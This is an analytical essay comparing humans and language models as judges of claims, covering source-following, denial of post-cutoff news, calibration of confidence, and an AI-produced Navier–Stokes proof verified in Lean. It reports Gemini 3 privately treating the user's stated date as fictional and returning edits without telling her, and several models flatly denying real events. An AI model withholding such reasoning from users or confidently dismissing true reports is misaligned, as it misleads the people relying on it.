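Two older studies come closer to comparing people with models. In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, Chen and colleagues (2024) had people and language models choose the better of two answers. The researchers then altered one answer, for instance by inserting a factual error or adding invented references or attractive formatting, and measured how often the choice shifted towards the altered answer. The changes swayed both people and models, though the effect varied with the judge and the type of change, so neither group's choices were a safe standard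 for judging the other's.

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) gave models web pages that disagreed about contested questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame causes cancer. The models mostly favoured pages that closely matched the question. Scientific references and a neutral tone, which people say they look for, made little difference. The study relied on earlier research for what people prefer and did not test people on the same pages.

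This differs from the Aurex results, in which describing the analyst's method greatly increased the analyst's influence. The age of the models, which are about two years apart, may explain the whole difference, but the added information also differed. A reference at the bottom of a web page is weak evidence about whether aspartame causes cancer, while 18 months of sales records from 2,400 accounts are directly relevant to how many customers Aurex keeps. It is reasonable for a reader or a model to give weight to the sales records, but a mistake to give still more weight when the message adds an interval that those records could not have produced.

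## Do people and models reject true claims because they are new?

The models in the Aurex experiment followed one source too readily. Language models can also reject a correct source, and the clearest cases involve events after their training cut-off.

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Just before 9 am Eastern time that day, *Wired* asked several AI systems why. According to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, the magazine used the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the AI search service Perplexity. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity suggested that any such reports were probably misinformation and added that Maduro was still president as of late 2025, which was true but no longer relevant. Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Gemini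 did not make this mistake.

Google's Gemini 3 was harder to correct in November 2025. *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had early access and could not get the model to accept that it was 2025. When he showed it news articles and images, Gemini called them AI-generated fakes and pointed out supposed giveaways in thumbnails from a real image search. Karpathy then realised he had forgotten to switch on the search tool.

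Gemini 2.5, the previous version, had a similar weakness. In the forum post *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user describes how the model attributed dates in 2025 to a faulty computer clock. When the user questioned this, it apologised, then wrote that 3 April 2025 was only about a year away.

### Why a new event looks like a false one

A model that can't search can only compare a claim with its training data. That data doesn't mention Maduro's capture and includes a lot of text in which he governs Venezuela. The model would have the same evidence if someone had made the story up.

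People draw conclusions from silence too, and often they are right to. If the United States had invaded Venezuela last year, a newspaper reader would have heard about it. We can write this inference as odds:

odds after finding no trace = odds before × P(no trace if it happened) / P(no trace if it didn't)

If an invasion before the cut-off has a 99% chance of leaving a trace in the training data, finding no trace divides the odds that it happened by 100. Events after the cut-off can't leave a trace, so there would be none whether or not an invasion happened, and its absence should not change the odds. Some doubt would still be sensible because invasions are rare, but a flat denial would not.

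The model therefore needs an accurate estimate of how much time has passed since its cut-off. The version of ChatGPT that *Wired* used had a cut-off in September 2024, sixteen months before the raid. Developers can put the current date in the instructions that the model receives before the user's message, but this doesn't always help. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, Alice Blair describes asking Gemini 3 to edit her newsletter about recent AI news. The instructions gave the date as 18 November 2025. In its reasoning, Gemini 3 treated that date as an imagined future and GPT-5, which existed, as fictional. It then returned its edits without telling her this.

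Models are also bad at detecting where their knowledge stops, so they often answer questions about later events instead of declining. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 declined 46.1% of such questions, while the 4-billion-parameter version declined only 12.6%. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past its published cutoff date.

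### What happened when the models could search

Two days after the raid, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked ChatGPT *Wired*'s question again, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) argues from this that the original error came from the automated decision about when to search, not from old training data. Searching costs money and slows the answer down, so chatbots don't do it for every question. Perplexity told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as likely fraud, so it devoted fewer resources to the answer.

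One repeat of one question is weak evidence, especially since far more had been written about the raid by then. But CJR is surely right that nobody retrained the model in two days. The two explanations are also compatible. The old data explains why ChatGPT didn't know about the raid, and it didn't find out because it didn't search, which a model has little reason to do if it assumes its knowledge is current.

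Karpathy's argument with Gemini 3 ended as soon as the model searched the web, although he had already shown it articles from the web. Perhaps the model gave more weight to pages it had fetched itself. That would be a defensible caution about sources, since users do try to trick chatbots with invented documents.

Gemini 3 Pro did not always trust its own searches, however. In *Gemini's hypothetical present*, from about February 2026, a user asked it who led the US Department of War. The model found the right pages, but in its reasoning it called them satire or an alternate reality because they were dated 2026. It still gave the correct name. The user reports that it nearly always reached a reasonable answer after a lot of wasted effort. In the Aurex case, some models endorsed the analyst despite justified doubts in their reasoning. Gemini also answered against its doubts, but this was lucky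 because the doubts were wrong.

These are all anecdotes from people who noticed something odd, so they can't tell us how often models deny real events.

### When new evidence conflicts with what a model learned

Controlled experiments seem at first to disagree about how often models reject claims that conflict with their own knowledge, but in some of them models rarely do. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that four of five models followed a single supplied source at least 94% of the time, whether their own knowledge of the answer was shaky or firm. It also cites an experiment in which models followed fluent passages over their own memory 96% of the time.

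*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found many such rejections. The researchers gave 13 language models a question, a reference answer and a candidate's answer, and asked each model whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. They then replaced the reference with a wrong answer. For example, if the answer to a question about a goalkeeper was Gianluigi Buffon, the new reference might be "Jens Lehmann" (another goalkeeper) or "Joyce John II" (not a footballer). A model that follows the instructions should accept a candidate who gives the new reference answer and reject one who gives the old answer.

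The table shows the percentage of verdicts that followed the reference on a set of science questions, first with the original reference and then with the replacement.

| Model | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 → 49.8 | 99.1 → 77.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 → 36.2 | 92.0 → 78.8 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 98.6 → 49.3 | 91.7 → 72.6 |
| Qwen 3 30B, with reasoning | 99.0 → 85.2 | 99.2 → 95.7 |
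| GPT-5 | 97.6 → 95.3 | 99.4 → 98.1 |

With the random replacements, GPT-4o scored no higher than 50%, which a marker would get by rejecting every candidate. The most common failure was rejecting an answer that matched the reference. The models could do the task, because the drop almost disappeared when the replacement matched the model's own belief.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability is general, but that is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's drop of less than three points. Reasoning also helped Qwen a great deal, though it did little for the models in the Aurex discussions. The references were in fact wrong, so a model that rejected "Joyce John II" was correct about the facts and failed only at marking. The concern is that it would also reject a reference that someone had correctly updated last week.

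The difference may depend on how firmly the model holds its existing belief. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) summarises earlier work in which models relied on memory for well-known facts and deferred to the supplied text when they were less confident. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the models in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* followed the source even when their knowledge was firm. That test didn't prompt them to recall what they had learned, whereas asking a marker whether an answer is correct may do so. How evidence is presented also matters, since the earlier experiments described in *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) found that coherent counter-evidence had a strong influence.

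The strength of existing beliefs may still help explain why models accepted the claims about Aurex and bixonimania while ChatGPT denied the raid. The models had learned nothing about Aurex's customers or bixonimania that could contradict those claims, but they had all learned who governed Venezuela. If this explanation is right, the true claims most likely to be rejected are those that overturn a well-known fact, and these are often the most important.

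### Doubt is not discrimination

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tested both a model and people on true and false claims about recent events. They collected 40 true claims about events after October 2023, the knowledge cut-off of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and had GPT-4o write 240 false claims about the same events. GPT-4o-mini, playing a series of simulated American adults, rated how believable each claim was from 1 to 7. A group of 749 real Americans rated 20 claims each.

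GPT-4o-mini gave the true claims an average rating of 4.03, almost exactly the middle of the scale, and the false ones 3.25. People rated the true claims roughly a point higher, at about 5.08, although they might have heard of some of the events. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the true claims 5.26, so not all language models underrate true claims about new events.

Guo and colleagues then told the evaluators about persuasion strategies common in misinformation, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority. This made Gemini worse at separating true claims from false ones. Its average for true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82 while its average for false claims did not fall, so the gap halved from 0.88 to 0.44. True reports also quote authorities and describe frightening things. When the briefing included a reminder that persuasive language doesn't make a claim false, the gap widened to 1.96.

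None of the briefings changed people's belief in the true claims much. The full briefing, with the reminder, didn't significantly improve their judgement overall, but it seemed to help with claims they found unfamiliar, where the gap grew by 0.42 points.

We can use the 1,000 claims from the first section, 100 of which are false, to show the harm of indiscriminate doubt. Suppose an evaluator always catches 80 of the false claims, and only its false-alarm rate changes.

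| True claims flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 80 of 125 (64%) | 2.49 |
| 30% | 270 | 80 of 350 (23%) | 1.37 |
| 80% | 720 | 80 of 800 (10%) | 0 |

In the last row, a flagged claim is no more likely to be false than one picked at random. An evaluator that flags everything, as Pradhan and Goley's models did when they reviewed single claims, also gets 10%. The false-alarm rates that Zubeldia and colleagues measured suggest that good AI reviewers flag true claims much less often than this. When an evaluator flags true and false claims equally often, its criticism is useful only if it names a specific flaw. A reader can check "the interval is 50 times too narrow for 2,400 accounts" in a minute, whereas "the sample may not be representative" could appear in a review of almost any study.

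Doubt that depends on a claim's date is harder to spot. Suppose evaluator B, which catches half of the false claims and flags 5% of the true ones, starts rejecting every claim about recent events. If 200 of the 1,000 claims are recent and 10% of those are false, as in the full set, B catches 60 false claims instead of 50 and would seem to have improved to anyone who counted only misses. But its false alarms rise from 45 to 216, and only 22% of its flags are right, down from 53%.

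A tendency to reject new claims may explain an odd result in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), where GPT-4o was more accurate on claims from after its training cut-off (80.45%) than on earlier ones (72.57%). The paper suggests that developers' later adjustments to the model helped. But fact-checkers mostly choose dubious claims to check, and over 75% of those in the large collection that Guo and colleagues used were false or misleading. If the claims from after the cut-off had a similar mix, a model that rejected all of them would score about 75%.

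### Novel proposals and rejected papers

People's doubts depend on their loyalties as well as the evidence. Pfänder and Altay found that people were considerably more sceptical of news that went against their politics (0.78 standard deviations), with no sign that they became better or worse at telling true from false, so the change was again in the criterion rather than in discrimination. The best evidence on doubts about novelty itself comes from science.

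Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment in a real grant competition at a leading research university. They randomly assigned each of 142 researchers 15 of the 150 proposals, which produced 2,130 scores. They measured each proposal's novelty by counting how many pairs of the medical subject terms describing it had never appeared together in the published literature. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals closer to their own field.

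The finding about experts' distance from a proposal is firmer than the one about novelty. Because proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, the researchers could compare the scores that near and distant experts gave to the same proposal. They could not make this comparison for novelty, since a proposal is equally novel whoever reads it. The more novel proposals may also have been worse or less likely to work. Boudreau and colleagues interpret the pattern as a bias in how people with limited attention evaluate new ideas. It could also be reasonable caution, because most untried combinations of ideas probably fail. Deciding between these explanations would require funding the low-scoring novel proposals and tracking their results.

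In *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, Kyle Siler and colleagues (2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three elite medical journals, of which 808 were eventually published. The three journals had rejected the 14 that went on to receive the most citations, including 12 that editors turned down without sending them to reviewers.

These rejections are weaker evidence of poor judgement than they seem, because the journals accepted only 62 of the 808 manuscripts. If they had picked 62 at random, they would still have missed all 14 about a third of the time (0.923¹⁴ ≈ 0.33). Their judgement was generally good: papers with better reviews later received more citations, and papers that editors rejected immediately received fewer than those they sent out for review. The 14 rejections do suggest that the editors were not especially good at recognising the most influential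 papers. They don't show that novelty was the reason, because highly cited papers aren't always especially novel and editors can reject a paper for reasons other than doubting its claims.

The evidence that people are biased against new truths is weaker than these studies' reputation suggests, and neither study measured whether anyone rejected a true claim as false. Both the reviewers and the chatbots compare something new with what they already know and may count a poor fit against it. A reviewer's doubt can come from expertise, such as having watched three similar projects fail, or from being used to one way of doing things, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

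ChatGPT's doubt about the Maduro news came from its training cut-off. This kind of error is easier to correct than a grant reviewer's doubt about a new idea, because a search could supply the missing news, while the reviewer can't see the results of an experiment that hasn't been run. But asking more copies of the same model is a poor safeguard, because they all have the same cut-off. Each of Boudreau's proposals had about 14 readers, whose different backgrounds could bias them in different ways.

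## Who judges better how likely they are to be wrong?

When ChatGPT denied the raid on Venezuela, it gave no sign of doubt. An evaluator is much more useful if it is less confident when it is wrong, because people then know which of its verdicts to check.

An evaluator's stated confidence can be good in two ways. One is calibration, which is how closely confidence matches how often the evaluator is right. The other is discrimination between the evaluator's own right and wrong answers, which means being more confident in the right ones. Discrimination is usually measured by the AUC, the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and an AUC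 of 1 means it separates them perfectly.

Suppose four evaluators each judge 100 claims and get 70 right. Half of the claims are easy, and each evaluator gets 45 of those right. The other half are hard, and each gets 25 right, no better than tossing a coin. The evaluators differ only in the confidence they state.

| Evaluator | Confidence on easy claims | Confidence on hard claims | Average gap from accuracy | AUC | Brier score |
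|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 25 points | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 90% | 50% | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 99% | 90% | 24.5 points | 0.74 | 0.25 |

For the Brier scores, a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

- Evaluator 1: 0.7 × (0.95 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.95 − 0)² ≈ 0.27
- Evaluator 3: half of the claims average 0.9 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.09, and the other half average 0.25, which gives 0.17.

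Evaluator 1 would have scored better by saying 50% every time. Evaluator 4 is almost as badly calibrated, but its past answers would show that it is right 90% of the time when it says 99%, and 50% of the time when it says 90%. Correcting for this would make its estimates match evaluator 3's. Evaluator 1's past answers would show only that it is right 70% of the time when it says 95%, whatever the claim.

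### Reviewers who are always sure

Some AI reviewers look like evaluator 1. Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, had nine open-weight models score conference papers out of 10 and state their confidence. Five of the models also scored the papers' ideas from the title, keywords and abstract alone, and their confidence in those scores ranged from about 50% to 100%. When the models read the full text, their confidence was nearly always between 70% and 100%, whether their score was close to the human reviewers' score or eight points above it.

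The full text did much less to improve accuracy, which Akella and colleagues measured as the distance from the median human score. The average distance fell by 0.1 to 0.4 points for four of the five models, but rose from 2.8 to 3.4 points for Llama 3.3. Models that wrote out their reasoning first were no better at matching confidence to accuracy.

The models' average scores were between 7.6 and 9.0, while most human medians were between 3 and 7. The models were within about a point of the human score on the papers that people rated highest, but were off by about 4.5 to 6 points on those that people rated 3 or lower. A reviewer who gave every paper an 8 would produce much the same pattern. The human score is an unreliable standard, since two human committees often disagree about the same paper, but that disagreement can't explain errors this large.

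The human reviewers' confidence varied much more than the models' did. It was highest for papers with middling scores and lower for very good or very bad ones. Akella and colleagues think this reflects real uncertainty, such as about papers outside a reviewer's field. That is plausible, but they did not test whether the confident human reviewers were more often right. The study is therefore good evidence that these models' confidence carried little information, but weak evidence that the human reviewers' confidence carried more.

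More capable models reviewed papers for Agents4Science, an October 2025 conference with AI systems as both lead authors and reviewers. The organisers, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored 253 papers from 1 to 6. Their report gives no confidence figures, but one analyst compiled them from the public reviews in *Can AI Replace Human Paper Reviewers?* (2026). All 751 AI reviews in that count gave the maximum confidence of 5, while human reviewers averaged 3.5. One paper received a 1 from one AI reviewer and a 6 from another, though both reported full confidence.

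An editor learns nothing from a number that never changes. The models may not have chosen it, because the software that submitted their reviews could have filled in a 5 by default.

In the same count, the AI reviewers scored papers about a point higher than people did. This comparison is skewed because human experts received only the 79 papers that the AI reviewers had scored at least 4 on average. Some of those papers would have reached that average because the AI reviewers happened to overrate them, so even unbiased AI reviewers would have looked generous.

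The organisers' figures suggest that Gemini accounted for most of the generous scoring. Its average score across all papers was 4.2, compared with 3.0 for Claude and 2.3 for GPT-5. On the 79 papers that people also reviewed, Gemini's score differed from the human one by an average of 2.7 points, compared with 1.1 for Claude and 0.9 for GPT-5. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", although the human reviewer suspected that its authors had reported only their positive results.

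The analyst also praises an AI reviewer, which gave a paper the lowest score for citing "GPT-5-2025-08-07", a model that supposedly didn't exist. But OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and the conference used it as one of its three reviewers. The AI reviewer had apparently rejected a true claim, with full confidence, because the claim was new.

### Predicting the results of new experiments

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known evidence in the models' favour, a test called BrainBench built from 200 abstracts published in 2023. Neuroscientists altered the result in each abstract, for example by changing "decreases" to "increases", and kept the rest consistent with the change. Test-takers pick the real abstract from the two versions, so guessing would score 50%.

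Fifteen language models averaged 81.4% accuracy, and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. Neuroscientists in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on each item averaged 66.2%.

The neuroscientists rated their own confidence. The models were not asked about theirs, or even which abstract was real. Instead, Luo and colleagues calculated each abstract's perplexity, a measure of how much a text surprises a model:

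perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Here p is the probability the model gave each token (a word or part of a word) after reading the tokens before it. If a model gave every token a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice, and the difference between the two perplexities as its confidence. For example, if the two versions had perplexities of 1.46 and 2.17, the model would have chosen the first with a confidence of 0.71.

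Accuracy rose with confidence for both the neuroscientists and the models. Luo and colleagues describe both as well calibrated, but this result shows the second quality, telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than calibration. The models' confidence was measured as a perplexity gap, and a gap of 0.71 is not a percentage, so it can't be compared with a rate of correct answers. Of the four evaluators, the result rules out 1 and 2 but can't distinguish 3 from 4.

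The models were also small by current standards, some with only 7 billion parameters. Versions tuned for conversation, the kind most people use, did worse than the untuned ones. The researchers found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts. But *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on text in reverse order also excelled at BrainBench, so a high score doesn't require reading a paper as a scientist would. The predictions are no less accurate for this, but a model that can pick out the real result may not be able to explain what is wrong with a false one.

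### People and chatbots estimate their own scores

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) asked people and chatbots, as a user would, to put their confidence into words and numbers. They ran five studies between late 2023 and March 2025, on subjects ranging from American football results to the Oscars.

The last study comes closest to testing how well people and chatbots judge unfamiliar claims. Its 30 questions were about an unnamed American university, and each had two possible answers. One question was whether engineering courses got higher student ratings than fine arts courses. The data behind the questions was not online. The 110 human participants took the quiz once each, and each chatbot took it 100 times. Afterwards, both the people and the chatbots estimated how many answers they had got right.

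| | Right answers | Own estimate | Average error of estimate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15.5 | 16.7 | 4.3 | 0.52 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 16.3 | 22.9 | 6.6 | 0.54 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 16.7 | 20.2 | 3.6 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.3 | 20.3 | 1.5 | 0.52 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.1 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 0.54 |

People overestimated their scores by only about one question on average, but the typical person's estimate was off by more than four. Some people guessed too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancelled out. ChatGPT's errors did not cancel out, because its estimates were all close to 23. A manager who wants a realistic level of confidence can therefore benefit from averaging several colleagues' opinions, but would gain little from asking ChatGPT several times.

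Nobody in this study had much idea which of their answers were right. This is unsurprising, since most scored only slightly above the 15 expected from guessing.

After taking a test, people sometimes estimated their own scores more accurately than before, while ChatGPT and Gemini often became less accurate. The clearest case was a drawing game with 20 sketches to identify. People got 12.4 right on average and afterwards estimated 12.9. Gemini 1.5 Flash predicted 10 before it started, got fewer than one right, and afterwards estimated 14.4.

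Across the five studies, the chatbots' estimates of their own scores were better than people's in 13 comparisons, about as good in four and worse in seven. Cash and colleagues conclude that chatbots are about as accurate as people, perhaps slightly more so. However, the participants were members of the public, and experts might judge their own limits better.

### Three ways to read a model's confidence

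These studies disagree partly because they read confidence in different ways. There are three common methods:

- **Stated confidence.** The researcher asks the model for a percentage or a rating.
- **Token probabilities.** For a multiple-choice question, the researcher reads the probability that the model gives to each answer letter and rescales these so that they add up to 1. For a short answer, the researcher can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability of "true".
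- **Agreement.** The researcher asks the same question many times and counts how often the answer is the same.

How well a model seems to judge its own accuracy depends on how its confidence is measured. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared stated confidence with token probabilities on 2,487 medical exam questions, using older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. When asked for their confidence, the models gave figures above 80% whether their answers were right or wrong. Their token probabilities were also high, but were significantly more likely to exceed 80% for correct answers. The token probabilities therefore contained some information about which answers were doubtful that was missing from the stated percentages.

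Token probabilities can help show how likely a model is to be wrong only if they are measured on the answer itself. Akella and colleagues also measured the perplexity of reviews written by two of their models. The medians were 1.24 and 1.35, which means the models were usually almost certain of the next word. This shows that the models could predict the usual wording of a review, but not that they gave the paper the right score.

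Agreement between repeated runs can mislead in a similar way. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) had GPT-4.1 estimate how likely learners were to get each step of a problem right. Estimates from different runs correlated at about 0.77, but they were too high by 33 percentage points on average, or 47 when the model had more context, and had almost no relationship to how the learners performed. GPT-4.1 was predicting other people's success and not its own, but the same caution applies to a model's estimates of its own accuracy, because a model that makes the same mistake every time will still give consistent answers.

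BrainBench and the study by Akella and colleagues do not contradict each other, because they used different tasks and different measures of confidence. BrainBench used the models' probabilities, while Akella and colleagues used ratings that the models wrote down. The less favourable result, from the written ratings, is the relevant one for chatbot users because they normally see only the words.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of a model's information about whether its answer is right fails to reach the reader. They showed people a question with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The table compares the AUC of the readers' estimates with the AUC of the model's own token probabilities.

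| Model and questions | Token probabilities | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The explanations gave readers little help in spotting wrong answers. Longer explanations made readers more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right. Most readers lacked specialist knowledge, so these results are not a fair comparison of human and machine judgement.

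Steyvers and colleagues tested a simple remedy. They had the models write explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". They then kept only the ratings where the phrase matched the token probability, to simulate a model that reports its doubts accurately. In those ratings, readers' confidence was better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. Readers evidently understand expressions of doubt and use them, provided the model expresses doubt at the right times.

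### Measurements from 2026

Most of these results come from models that developers have since replaced, and newer models state their confidence more accurately. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measures accuracy, calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) and the Brier score.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.198 | 0.213 |
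| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 0.124 | 0.191 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.344 | 0.367 |

An evaluator that was right 76% of the time and always gave its confidence as 76% would have a Brier score of 0.18. Claude Opus 4.6 had the same accuracy but a much better score, so it must have been fairly good at giving its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. The small Flash-Lite model, although as recent as Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored worse than if it had said 50% every time.

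An entry called "Human Tester" has the lowest calibration error on the benchmark, meaning its confidence matched its accuracy most closely. Opus 4.6 has the best Brier score, so its probabilities were more useful overall. However, a Brier score also rewards knowing the answers, which is a different skill from judging how likely one is to be wrong.

Models from different developers still differ a great deal. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all of its answers in the top confidence band. In the easier of two conditions, its average confidence in that band was 98.5%, but 83% of those answers were right. Sol is therefore like evaluator 1, but more accurate. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the same condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

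*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) tested whether models could name the person who wrote a text, and they mostly failed. A well-calibrated model should therefore state low confidence in its answers on this task.

| Model | Right answers | Average confidence | Wrong with confidence of 80% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.9% | 14.9% | 0.4% |
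| Gemini 4 Argon | 14.8% | 22.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.9% | 13.9% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5% | 43% | 5.1% |

Three of these models predicted fairly accurately how often they would succeed, and Claude slightly underestimated itself. DeepSeek was more than eight times as confident as it should have been. The uniform certainty that Akella and colleagues found is therefore not a fixed property of language models, though any particular model may still show it.

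Naming an author is a different task from checking a claim, and these results include no people for comparison. A better test would give experts and current models the same new claims and ask both for their confidence. *A Scientific Claim Stability Framework for Evaluating MRI Morphometry Pipelines* (Can, Tran and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this design. Three specialists and two AI reviewers, ChatGPT and Gemini, rated 60 claims about brain scans and gave their confidence in each from 1 to 5. But the framework deliberately uses no agreed standard of which claims are true, so its results can't be used to measure calibration.

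## What happens when claims arrive faster than people can understand them?

Mathematics has an agreed standard of truth, which the study of brain-scan claims lacked. A proof either establishes its theorem or doesn't, and a computer can sometimes check which. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its AI agents had solved one of the best-known problems in the field, mathematicians quickly accepted the result, but then spent weeks trying to work out how the proof worked and whether it answered the question they cared about.

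### Four days to a proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (how strongly the fluid resists flowing) and f is any external force, such as gravity. The first equation is Newton's second law for a small piece of fluid, and the second means that the fluid can't be compressed. The open question was whether a flow that starts smooth can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite within a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so if a flow did blow up, the equations would no longer describe a real fluid. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for an answer.

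According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company started work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. It assigned different problems to different groups of AI agents. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to show that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity can blow up. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them this result. The group that succeeded had around 10,000 agents and finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model than the one that found the proof, took another 17 hours to produce a formal version that a computer could check. OpenAI published both versions on 8 September.

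The approach is easier to see if we rearrange the first equation:

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − νΔu

Anyone can write down a flow whose speed becomes infinite and use this formula to find the force that would produce it. Normally the force becomes infinite too, which proves nothing interesting. The agents found a vortex that shrinks, stretches and speeds up in a way that makes the large terms on the right side of the formula almost cancel, so the force stays smooth even as the speed becomes infinite. Howlett (2026) reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed this method, called forcing.

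The written proof is 166 pages long. Two weeks after its release, mathematicians quoted in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) said they believed it but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, complained that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University called it terribly written. He is not a neutral judge, because he was working on a related proof and suspects that OpenAI knew about his approach, which OpenAI denies. But he also said the announcement had forced him to rush out his own results, and that those weren't well written either.

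The agents' working notes are too long to help human readers. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving Navier–Stokes and produced about 130 billion tokens, or perhaps 100 billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 3,000 years to read them all.

### Why mathematicians believed a proof they couldn't follow

They believed it mainly because of the formal version, written in a programming language called Lean. A person or an AI system writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof as code, which fails to compile if any step doesn't follow by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions or something already proved. Lean does allow the keyword "sorry" as a placeholder for a missing step, so anyone relying on a formal proof has to check that it contains no placeholders and no extra axioms.

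Lean checks a claim only by its content, regardless of whether the code came from a famous professor or a chatbot. It checks the end of a long proof as strictly as the beginning, and it doesn't skip the algebra on the assumption that the author probably got it right.

But a proof that compiles settles only one of three questions:

1. Does the formal proof establish the formal statement?
2. Does the formal statement say what people meant?
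3. Does the written paper give the same argument as the formal proof?

OpenAI's code compiled, and Gómez-Serrano told NPR that this was the basis for the apparent consensus that the proof was correct. That is a good reason to accept the answer to the first question. The answers to the other two depend on the translation between ordinary mathematical writing and Lean, which Lean can't check.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example of how the statement can go wrong. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. There is no such n, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. The book then defines r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. This equation is meaningless because r does not exist, even though it looks like school algebra.

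An AI system could still translate the passage into code that compiles. Lean's standard function for finding the smallest number in a set returns 0 if the set is empty. The code would therefore take n to be 0 and r to be 1, and the algebra would work. Someone who only checked that the code compiled would think Lean had confirmed the textbook passage.

To catch this, a person has to read the definitions and the final statement, but not the proof. This saves a great deal of reading when the proof is long, and it is the best argument for formal proofs of AI-written mathematics. But the reader still has to know what the definitions should be.

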